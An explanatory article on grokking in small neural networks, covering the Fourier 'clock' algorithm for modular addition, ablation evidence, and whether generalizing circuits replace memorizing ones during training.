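# Grokking: Do Generalizing Circuits Replace Memorizing Ones?

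## What is grokking, and what would it mean for one circuit to replace another?

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on examples outside the training set, then learns to solve those too after much more training on the same data. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which "to grok" means to understand something thoroughly.

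In the usual explanation of grokking, one mechanism inside the network stores the training answers, and a second, which computes answers by a rule, eventually replaces it. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "replaces" means.

### The 2022 experiments

Power and colleagues used small tables, each listing every equation of the form a ∘ b = c for one operation, such as modular addition (adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, here 97). They trained a network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and the network could learn the structure only from which symbols occurred together. They tried a dozen operations, including subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations of five objects.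 The network was a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved from chance until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss, a measure of error explained below, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began to fall. At step 10,000 the curves looked like ordinary overfitting, and anyone watching them would probably have stopped the run.

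The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise almost together. On the permutation task, when 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so having less data slowed generalization but not memorization. On a few operations, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

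Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks on addition modulo 113. The networks showed the delay when trained on 30–50% of the table. With 60% or more the delay disappeared, and with 10% or 20% the networks had still not generalized after 40,000 passes through the data. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 297 successful runs on modular arithmetic. In this formula, the time to generalize falls roughly with the square of the training fraction, so doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter. For the permutation task, the formula would predict a slowdown of about 8% for each percentage point of data removed, which is much too small. Kataria tried no fraction below 30%, so the formula is probably unreliable near the point where networks stop generalizing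 at all.

Weight decay, a training penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, also affects generalization. On the permutation task, Power and colleagues found that networks trained with it needed less than half as much data as they did with most other changes tried. In Kataria's sweep, nearly all configurations generalized at a decay strength of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand tiny networks on a simpler task and found that raising the penalty helped only up to a point. As it rose, the networks went from fitting only their training data to generalizing late, then to generalizing without delay, and finally to learning nothing.

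Some networks have grokked without weight decay, though Nanda and colleagues got no grokking without it or some other form of regularization (any device that discourages overfitting). The famous division run used no weight decay, which later papers sometimes get wrong. For example, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, cite the 2022 work as showing that weight decay is required. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also describes networks that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and whose weights grew.

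Chance also affects the length of the delay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five copies of a network, identical except for the random seed, on addition modulo 97. Four generalized after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized when the run ended at step 400,000.

### Inside a small transformer

Much of the evidence about replacement comes from the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, so that network is a good example for showing the parts. It has one layer and takes three symbols as input: a, b and an equals sign.

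- The **embedding** turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers.
- **Attention** moves information between positions. Here it carries information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear.
- The **MLP** (multilayer perceptron) is a bank of 512 neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative.
- The **unembedding** converts the result into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Such a score is a **logit**, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

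*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that attention and the MLP each add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Because these outputs are summed, a researcher can subtract one and see what the network does without it.

A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and the **loss** on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Training loss is the average over the training examples, and test loss is the average over the others. Of the two, only the training loss affects the weights. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. Nanda and colleagues' network finished with a test loss of about 0.0000002.

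A network that already gets every training example right has not reached zero loss. It can still lower the loss by making the correct logits larger, and the easiest way to do that is to make the weights larger. Weight decay pushes against this. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training reduces as

training loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

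where θ stands for all the weights, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖ is the **parameter norm**, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. So the weights keep moving long after the training accuracy has reached 100%, and they move towards arrangements that produce large logits cheaply.

Researchers save copies of the weights, called **checkpoints**, during training. A checkpoint lets them examine the network as it was at, say, step 5,000, even with methods they devised after the run finished.

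A **circuit** is a part of the network's weights and activations (the internal values it computes for a given input) that carries out an identifiable computation. The *generalizing circuit* computes answers using a rule that also works on unseen examples. In modular addition, this rule uses waves at a few frequencies, called the *key frequencies*. The *memorizing circuit* is whatever gives correct answers on training examples but not on unseen ones. This definition is looser because it specifies the circuit's results but not how it works.

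"Memorizing" networks can generalize a little. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) noticed that networks trained on addition score above chance on unseen pairs well before they grok, by the amount expected if they had learned only that a + b equals b + a. Manir and Rupa's main run seems to show the same thing. Its test accuracy before the jump was 19.9%, which they describe as near chance, although chance among 97 answers is about 1%. Their network adds the two embeddings together, so it gives the same answer for either order. Their training set held 20% of all pairs, which means about 20% of the test pairs appeared in it in reverse order.

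The last tool is **ablation**, which means deleting or overwriting a component and measuring how the network's performance changes. After training, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the logits except the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%. In four more networks with the same design, they removed only the key frequencies, and the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11, worse than random guessing.

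### Three claims in one word

Kataria sums up the earlier work by writing that "Fourier-feature circuits replace memorization lookup tables". A sentence like this can imply at least three claims.

**Takeover** means the generalizing circuit comes to determine the network's outputs. **Removal** means the memorizing circuit disappears from the weights. **New construction** means the generalizing circuit consists of parts the network did not use while memorizing.

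None of these three claims implies the others. Varma and colleagues, whose theory is one of the main versions of the replacement account, expect training to end in a mixture of a strong generalizing circuit and a weak memorizing one, which is takeover with incomplete removal. A network could also dismantle its memorizing circuit and build the generalizing one from the same neurons. All three claims assume that the network has a memorizing circuit to begin with, which may not always be true. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar late jump in a network that cannot memorize its data.

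The distinction matters because people study a network at a particular moment in training to predict what it will do. If gains in capability rebuild the network's machinery, a description made before the gain may not fit the network after it. How badly it fails depends on the kind of replacement. After takeover alone, the old description is still true of part of the network but is a poor guide to its behaviour. After removal, it describes a circuit that no longer exists. After new construction, the parts that produce the network's behaviour are ones an earlier analyst had every reason to ignore.

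### What would count as evidence

Takeover is the easiest to test, because it concerns the network's outputs. If the supposed generalizing circuit has taken over, the network should give the same answers when only that circuit is kept, and mostly wrong answers when only that circuit is deleted. If the answers stay the same after the deletion, or if the rest of the network still changes them, takeover has not happened or is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues run the first half of this test at every checkpoint by measuring the *restricted loss*, the loss with only the key frequencies left in the logits.

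Merrill and colleagues did something similar with a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at three positions, which the network has to discover. Only six or eight of the 1,000 neurons control the final network's output. At the moment of grokking, those few neurons begin to reproduce the whole network's answers on test data, and the remaining neurons become less accurate. This kind of test has to cover all of training, because a circuit can exist before it controls the network's output. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general algorithm in modular addition as present but drowned out by "noise" from the memorized one until late in training.

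Testing whether the memorizing circuit has been removed requires the opposite experiment, which deletes the generalizing circuit and checks whether the network can still answer its *training* examples. Nanda and colleagues call the training loss without the key frequencies the *excluded loss*. If it stays low, something else in the network still holds the answers, so the memorizing circuit has not been removed. A high excluded loss does not establish removal, because a memorizing circuit that had only shrunk, or had come to share the deleted frequencies, would also produce one. A stricter test would compare performance on training and unseen examples after the deletion. Any remaining advantage on the training examples would show that some memorization remained.

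Measurements of size are even more ambiguous. In the 14 runs where Kataria tracked the parameter norm across a real delay between memorization and generalization, it fell to a median of 0.42 of its value at memorization, but the total doesn't show which circuit's weights shrank. Merrill and colleagues found that individual neurons active during memorization later died out, which is much closer to what the claim requires. But some simplification also happens without a generalizing circuit. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) includes seven runs that memorized and never generalized. In these, the effective rank of one weight matrix (roughly, the number of independent directions it uses) fell by 15–23% late in training, against about 60% in the runs that grokked. Evidence that the memorizing circuit was removed therefore has to show more than this baseline change.

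To test for new construction, researchers have to find the parts each circuit uses at different checkpoints and measure the overlap. The less overlap there is, the stronger the support for the claim. Minegishi and colleagues kept the largest weights at each checkpoint and compared successive sets. The sets changed fastest when test accuracy was rising fastest, which fits new construction. But they also took a network that had only memorized, froze its weights, and trained only the choice of which weights to delete. Test accuracy reached 92%, so most of what a generalizing circuit needs was apparently already there. This result is a little less striking because earlier research had found usable subnetworks even inside random, untrained networks.

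One circuit can also contain the other entirely. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems and found that the generalizing circuits appeared to be subsets of the memorizing ones. In those models, memorization was built on top of a computation that already worked, whereas in grokking memorization comes first.

The answer can also depend on whether one looks at whole neurons or at something finer. In the parity network, the generalizing circuit uses only six of 1,000 neurons, which leaves plenty of room for a separate memorizing circuit. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 MLP neurons end up tuned mainly to a single key frequency. Unless the memorizing circuit used only the other 79, the two circuits must share neurons, and the generalizing circuit can be new only at a finer level, such as the pattern of weights running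 into each neuron.

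## How does a trained network add modulo a prime?

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds numbers roughly as a clock does. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Each number on the clock corresponds to an angle of the hour hand, and adding hours adds angles. A sum that passes 12 wraps around without an extra step, because a full turn returns the hand to where it started.

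For addition modulo 113, the dial has 113 positions instead of 12. The network uses several dials, whose hands move at different speeds. Adding 1 moves the hand 14/113 of a turn on one dial and 35/113 on another. The numbers 14 and 35 are the *frequencies* of those dials. Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication, after Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns into waves of different frequencies.

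### The algorithm step by step

For a given frequency k, a step of 1 covers an angle of w = 2πk/p radians, where 2π radians is a full turn.

1. The embedding replaces a with the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the tip of the hand on a dial of radius 1. The network doesn't need to do any trigonometry for this, because the embedding is only a table with one row per symbol, and training can put any numbers in the rows.

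2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

4. The unembedding adds up the results for all the frequencies in use, each with its own weight αₖ:

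   logit for c = Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or p, so the angle is either zero or k turns. Every frequency then contributes its maximum, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are easy for a neural network. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so the output weights can store them, and the rest is a weighted sum. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, and most of a network's operations only scale and add.

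When p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p−1 gives each number its own place on the dial. By contrast, a hand that moved four hours at every step on a 12-hour dial would visit only three places, and 0, 3, 6 and 9 would all land on the same one. Frequencies k and p−k have the same cosines, which leaves (p−1)/2 distinct frequencies, or three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

### A worked example, and why one frequency is not enough

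Let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, and the remainder after division by 7 is 1.

At frequency 1, each step covers a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The network finds the same position from the cosines and sines of the two angles. The cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the sine is (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78, which are the coordinates of 1 on the dial.

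Steps 3 and 4 then give the following logits, if every frequency has a weight of 1:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
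| All three | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Frequency 1 alone narrowly picks the right answer, 1, which scores 1 while its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62. Frequency 2 puts those neighbours further from the right answer on its dial, so adding it widens the lead to 2 against 0.40. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3, and the waves largely cancel at every other answer, leaving a score of −0.5. Converted to probabilities, these logits give the right answer 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with all three.

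With a larger p, a single frequency does much worse. On any one dial with 113 positions, the right answer scores 1 and an answer 1/113 of a turn away scores 0.998. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as the next-best one, the network would have to multiply its logits by about 4,500, which would take large weights that weight decay penalizes. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and the next-best scores 2.59, so a multiplier of about 3 is enough.

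Combining frequencies rules out wrong answers that score highly at only some of them. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores highly at both (0.994 and 0.961), but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to put the right answer well ahead of every other, even if the frequencies are random. For p = 113, their formula guarantees that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead of more than 0.4. This guarantee is cautious, and the five frequencies above give a lead of 2.41. Networks can also learn to use a single frequency, but McCracken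 and colleagues found this only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

### The evidence that a real network does this

Nanda and colleagues mainly study the one-layer transformer described earlier. Its attention layer has four *heads*, separate copies of the attention mechanism that work in parallel. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, using AdamW, a standard training algorithm with built-in weight decay, which they set to a strength of 1. Each of the 40,000 training steps used the whole training set, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps. The evidence below comes from the finished network.

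**Periodic weights.** In the network's embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies have more than a negligible size, and the later parts of the network make significant use of only five, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The small number matters because any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at the 56 frequencies. This finding shows that the network works with positions on circles, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because Zhong and colleagues found similar circular embeddings in networks that add by a different procedure, which they call the pizza algorithm.

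**Trigonometric identities.** The path from the neurons to the logits gives more specific evidence. If the algorithm is right, the output weights should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Ten such patterns do reproduce the weights, with an error below 0.55% of their size. Each pattern reads off one weighted sum of the neurons, and that sum should be the cosine or sine of the summed angle. For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

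44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The identity in step 2 requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's coefficients differ in size by about 2%. For each of the ten sums, a single cosine or sine of the summed angle accounts for 93–98% of the variance across inputs.

The final formula, in step 4, also fits well. With only its five weights fitted to the data, it explains 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 pairs).

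**Single-frequency neurons.** Each of 433 neurons is tuned mainly to one key frequency, which explains more than 85% of the variance in its output. The formula fitted to each neuron contains a constant, the cosines and sines of wa and wb, and products of these. Each neuron's outgoing weights carry the same frequency as the neuron. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. The network therefore processes the five key frequencies largely in parallel, on separate groups of neurons.

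**Ablations.** A close fit could still describe something the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten cosine and sine patterns between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
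| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosines and sines of summed angles in the neurons | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five-term formula | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| For comparison: equal probability for all 113 answers | 4.73 |

The most informative figure is the loss of 5.27 with the ten patterns removed, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 0.5%, compared with 0.9% for blind guessing. The improvements in the other rows are large as percentages but tiny in absolute terms. A fall in loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ means the right answer's probability rises from 0.99999976 to 0.99999993. This is good evidence that the network doesn't need the deleted material, but fairly weak evidence that the material was doing harm.

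Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did no damage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control for addition modulo 31. It ranks the frequencies by the size of the first-layer weights, without looking at any data, and compares the top ones with random sets of the same size. These networks also depended on their leading frequencies.

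These results pass both halves of the test for takeover, though the evidence is strongest for this one network. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with other settings, the formula for the logits usually explained more than 85% of the variance. It explained only 64% for a network trained on 80% of the pairs, and 71–74% for three networks trained with mild dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Those three were also slightly less accurate, and Nanda and colleagues suspect they needed more training.

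The same algorithm can perform multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime first convert each number to an exponent and then add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the numbers themselves, found all frequencies present, and concluded that these networks used a messier method.

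### How neurons multiply

*The Discrete-Log Clock* describes the algorithm for addition as "fully reverse-engineered", and Nanda and colleagues make the same claim. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They point out that the earlier work showed the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. A ReLU neuron, which outputs zero when its input is negative, has no direct way to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb).

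Attention does part of the multiplying. Each head in the network of Nanda and colleagues splits its attention between a and b, and the split varies as a wave in a and b. The head multiplies these attention weights by the information it carries, which is also made of waves, and the result contains products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). Two of the four heads supply such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. In the other two heads, the varying parts of the attention cancel, and the two together only amplify all five frequencies. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP.

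Squaring is one way to get a product out of a sum, since (u+v)² = u² + 2uv + v². ReLU equals half of x plus half of |x|, and |x|, like x², rises on both sides of zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested whether the network relies on this similarity. They trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, the level of chance, with x or x³, which are negative on one side of zero.

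A single neuron still produces a good deal besides the product. Suppose a neuron squares its input and its wave starts at an offset φ, called its phase. He and colleagues show that its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The algorithm needs the first term in the square brackets. The other two are errors, but they depend on φ, so they cancel when many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among biased voters. In their trained networks, the phases were nearly evenly spread, and the wave in each neuron's output weights had twice the phase of the wave in its input weights, as the formula assumes.

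The cancellation can work with only a few neurons. Pearce and colleagues gave a small network a ready-made circular embedding for addition modulo 67, and it reached perfect accuracy with five neurons and 20 weights. The neurons settled at nearly even spacing around the circle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks whose weights are cosine waves with random phases, the probability of getting the right sum approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

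Yip and colleagues treat the same cancellation as a problem in calculus. If a network had infinitely many neurons with every possible phase, the sum over neurons would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the wave that step 3 calls for. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each one acts like a rectangle in the approximation of an area under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, with p = 59, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3–5%. They trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and within that group the error was below 10% in 82% of the cases they checked.

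Yip and colleagues also apply a stricter standard, that an explanation should let someone guarantee the MLP's accuracy from the weights alone, without trying every input. Their explanation gives only a loose guarantee, an upper bound of 48–70% on an error that is actually 3–5%. They attribute the difference to gaps in their understanding, particularly of how errors in neighbouring rectangles offset each other.

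This work on the MLP comes from networks with fixed attention or none, so it applies to Nanda and colleagues' network only by analogy. The formula for a single neuron also contains the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2), which weakens the signal when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the dial. Such a factor is characteristic of the pizza algorithm. A formula without it fits the logits of Nanda and colleagues' main network well, perhaps because attention does some of the multiplying there.

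### What does not fit

The remaining 79 neurons, about 15% of the total, do not closely match any single key frequency. Nanda and colleagues left them unchanged when they replaced the other 433 with formulas, so this test gives no information about them. In another test in the table, they kept only the cosines and sines of summed angles throughout the MLP, and the loss fell. The 79 neurons may contribute to those waves, possibly by mixing several frequencies, but the right answers don't depend on anything else they compute.

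Two other findings are not fully explained. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network barely use, and the five-term formula doesn't account for 5% of the variance in the logits. Some of this variance probably comes from multiplying with ReLU, since a limited number of neurons never cancels the unwanted waves exactly. Some could also be left over from memorization.

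The ablations in the table can't separate these two possibilities. That would take a test on the training examples, such as the excluded loss.

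## What changes inside the network between memorizing and generalizing?

Nanda and colleagues found that the generalizing circuit in their main training run formed while the test loss was still flat. They identified the five frequencies the finished network used, then measured how much each earlier checkpoint relied on them.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss and excluded loss both use a Fourier transform of the logits. For each answer c, the logits for all pairs (a, b) form a 113 by 113 grid, which the transform rewrites as a sum of 12,769 components. To get the restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant and the 20 components that make up the waves in a+b at the key frequencies, set the others to zero, and compute the loss. To get the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies. They compute the excluded loss only on the training pairs, because a memorizing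 circuit gives right answers only for those pairs.

A network that ran only the clock algorithm would have a restricted loss close to zero. Its excluded loss would be about 4.7, the value for random guessing, because deleting the key frequencies would leave it nothing to compute the answer with. A network that had only memorized would show roughly the opposite result. Nanda and colleagues expect memorized answers to be spread across all 12,769 components, so deleting 20 of them should do little damage.

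Both measures can be computed only after training, because they use the key frequencies of the finished network. Four more runs with different random seeds each ended up with three or four key frequencies, in a different combination every time.

### Three phases of one run

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases.

| | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
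|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without help from the five frequencies.

Circuit formation takes 8,000 steps and doesn't show in the ordinary loss curves. The excluded loss rises during this phase, which means that the network without its key frequencies is getting worse at the examples it had memorized. The training loss doesn't rise, so the key frequencies must be compensating. The generalizing circuit therefore takes over gradually on the training examples, before the test loss changes.

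In the cleanup phase, the test loss drops, and the sum of the squared weights, which had been falling smoothly, falls sharply. The embedding and the output weights become concentrated on fewer frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues track with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes.

The "noise" that *A Toy Model of Universality* describes would explain why the test loss stays high while a working circuit is forming. The logits of the two circuits add up, and the memorizing circuit's output on an unseen pair is usually wrong. Suppose the clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 8 and every other answer 0, while the memorizing circuit adds 12 to one wrong answer. The right answer then has a probability of 1.8%, compared with 96% without the memorizing circuit. A circuit that could already solve the task can therefore have almost no effect on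 test accuracy.

By the cleanup phase, the excluded loss has levelled off, so the rest of the network is no longer losing much of its ability to answer training examples. Cleanup is probably removing its wrong output on unseen pairs. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the memorizing circuit added almost nothing to the logit of the right answer after about step 4,000, but the test loss kept falling. They too infer that training was still removing wrong logits on the test pairs.

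All five runs with the main design had finished memorizing by about step 1,400. Circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each run, but the order of events was the same. A two-layer transformer also showed a fairly smooth change in excluded loss before it grokked.

### The memorizing circuit as a remainder

None of these measurements identifies the memorizing circuit directly. Nanda and colleagues treat it as whatever is left after they delete the key frequencies. Varma and colleagues similarly subtract the waves cos(w(a+b−c)) at all 56 frequencies and assign the remainder to memorization. They say they don't understand the algorithm behind memorization and so can't isolate it by its own features. They also assume that only memorizing and generalizing circuits matter for the loss.

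This way of dividing the logits is biased towards the generalizing circuit. Even a network that only memorizes has high logits where a+b equals c, at least on its training pairs, because the answers it memorized are correct. Part of that pattern looks like waves in a+b−c, so the subtraction assigns it to the generalizing circuit. In some runs, the remainder counted strongly against the right answer on training examples. Varma and colleagues think this is probably a result of the overlap.

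In the run described above, they observed that the generalizing circuit's logit for the right answer had already passed the memorizing circuit's by about step 1,500. If that is accurate, the generalizing circuit was growing during what Nanda and colleagues call the memorization phase. But because of the bias, some of this apparent growth could be memorization miscounted as generalization.

There may be more than one memorizing circuit. Varma and colleagues distinguish at least two memorization algorithms, one that gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a) and one that doesn't.

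*To grok or not to grok* (2023) examines the weights of memorizing networks more directly, measuring how strongly each neuron in a two-layer network concentrates on a few frequencies. The scores are generally higher in the network that has grokked than in the memorizing one, so the neurons are less regular before grokking. These scores don't show whether the irregular weights already contain a faint version of the final pattern.

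### Competition inside each neuron

He and colleagues argue that they do. To produce grokking, they trained their 512-neuron network on addition modulo 23, using 75% of the 529 pairs and a weight decay of 2. At step 2,200, when memorization ended, one frequency already stood out in the neurons they show, with smaller amounts of other frequencies mixed in. They call this a "perturbed Fourier solution". It answers every training pair correctly but fails on new pairs.

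They trace the leading frequency to the random initial weights. Addition modulo 23 has 11 possible frequencies, and every neuron begins with waves at all 11 in both its input and its output weights, each with a magnitude and a phase. Training eventually makes a neuron's output phase ψ twice its input phase φ. The gap before then, D = 2φ − ψ, is called the *phase misalignment* and is random at the start of training.

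While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the others. If α is the magnitude of its input wave and β the magnitude of its output wave, then

rate of change of α ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

rate of change of β ≈ p · α² · cos D

Under a third equation, D moves towards zero. Since α and β appear on the right-hand side, a wave grows faster the larger it already is, and also when it is better aligned. If two frequencies have equal magnitude but one is misaligned by 10 degrees and the other by 80, the first starts out growing nearly six times as fast, and its lead then widens. A wave misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks at first. In the end, one frequency dominates the neuron, and which one depends largely on the initial random numbers. He et al. call this a lottery.

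They prove a version of this for frequencies that start with equal magnitudes, where the least misaligned frequency comes to dominate with high probability. But the proof assumes tiny initial weights, neurons that square their inputs, and training on the complete table. Grokking cannot occur in that setting because there are no unseen pairs, so the connection to grokking rests on what they observed in networks trained on part of the table.

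After step 2,200 of the grokking run, the training loss still pushes the weights to grow, while weight decay shrinks them. The leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing, the minor ones shrink, and the test loss drops sharply. Around step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay is the main force left. The weights then shrink overall, and test accuracy climbs slowly to 100%.

Here, the weights were still growing as the test loss dropped, whereas in the main run of Nanda and colleagues they shrank. A falling parameter norm is therefore not a reliable sign that cleanup has begun, even within modular addition.

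The delay in this experiment is also fairly mild. Like Manir and Rupa's network, this one always gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), and its test accuracy was already about 70% when memorization ended. With this split, only about 40 of the 132 test pairs would have no mirror image in the training set, and the later improvement in accuracy is on those pairs.

The same symmetry determines the order in which the network memorizes, so even this "memorizing" network was not storing its examples one by one. After about 1,000 steps, it had mastered the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set. Its accuracy on the others, roughly a quarter of the set, had fallen from chance to zero, and it learned them only later. He and colleagues describe this as going from common to rare. It presumably happens because a pair and its mirror image push the weights in the same direction.

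### Can the algorithm be read out early?

If the memorizing weights already contain a rough form of the algorithm, it should be possible to extract it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tried this with two-layer networks of 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Swaroop took the first checkpoint at which a network got 99% of its training examples right, when its test accuracy was 0.00%.

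For each neuron, Swaroop kept only the strongest frequency and three phases, one each for the input weights from a, the input weights from b, and the output weights. Swaroop then built a new network from clean waves of equal size with those frequencies and phases. Averaged over 15 seeds, these networks scored 85% on the unseen pairs. The same procedure applied to random weights scored about 1%, so clean waves aren't enough without the right phases. The phases were mostly right before grokking.

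A test accuracy of zero is worse than chance, probably because no answer appears twice in any row or column of the addition table. If a training pair shares a number in the same position with an unseen pair, the two have different answers, so a network that relies on such similarities will be steered away from the right answer.

When Swaroop's rebuilt networks kept the original magnitudes and biases (constants added to each neuron's input) instead of using equal waves, accuracy at this early checkpoint was much lower, between 37% and 63% depending on how many training labels had been corrupted. The memorizing network's neurons are therefore uneven, and part of the later change is that they even out. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reports something similar from a simulation in which the training loss stayed at exactly zero and only the pressure towards smaller weights remained. The network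 began to generalize after about 1,000 steps, and its circles became equal in size as it did so.

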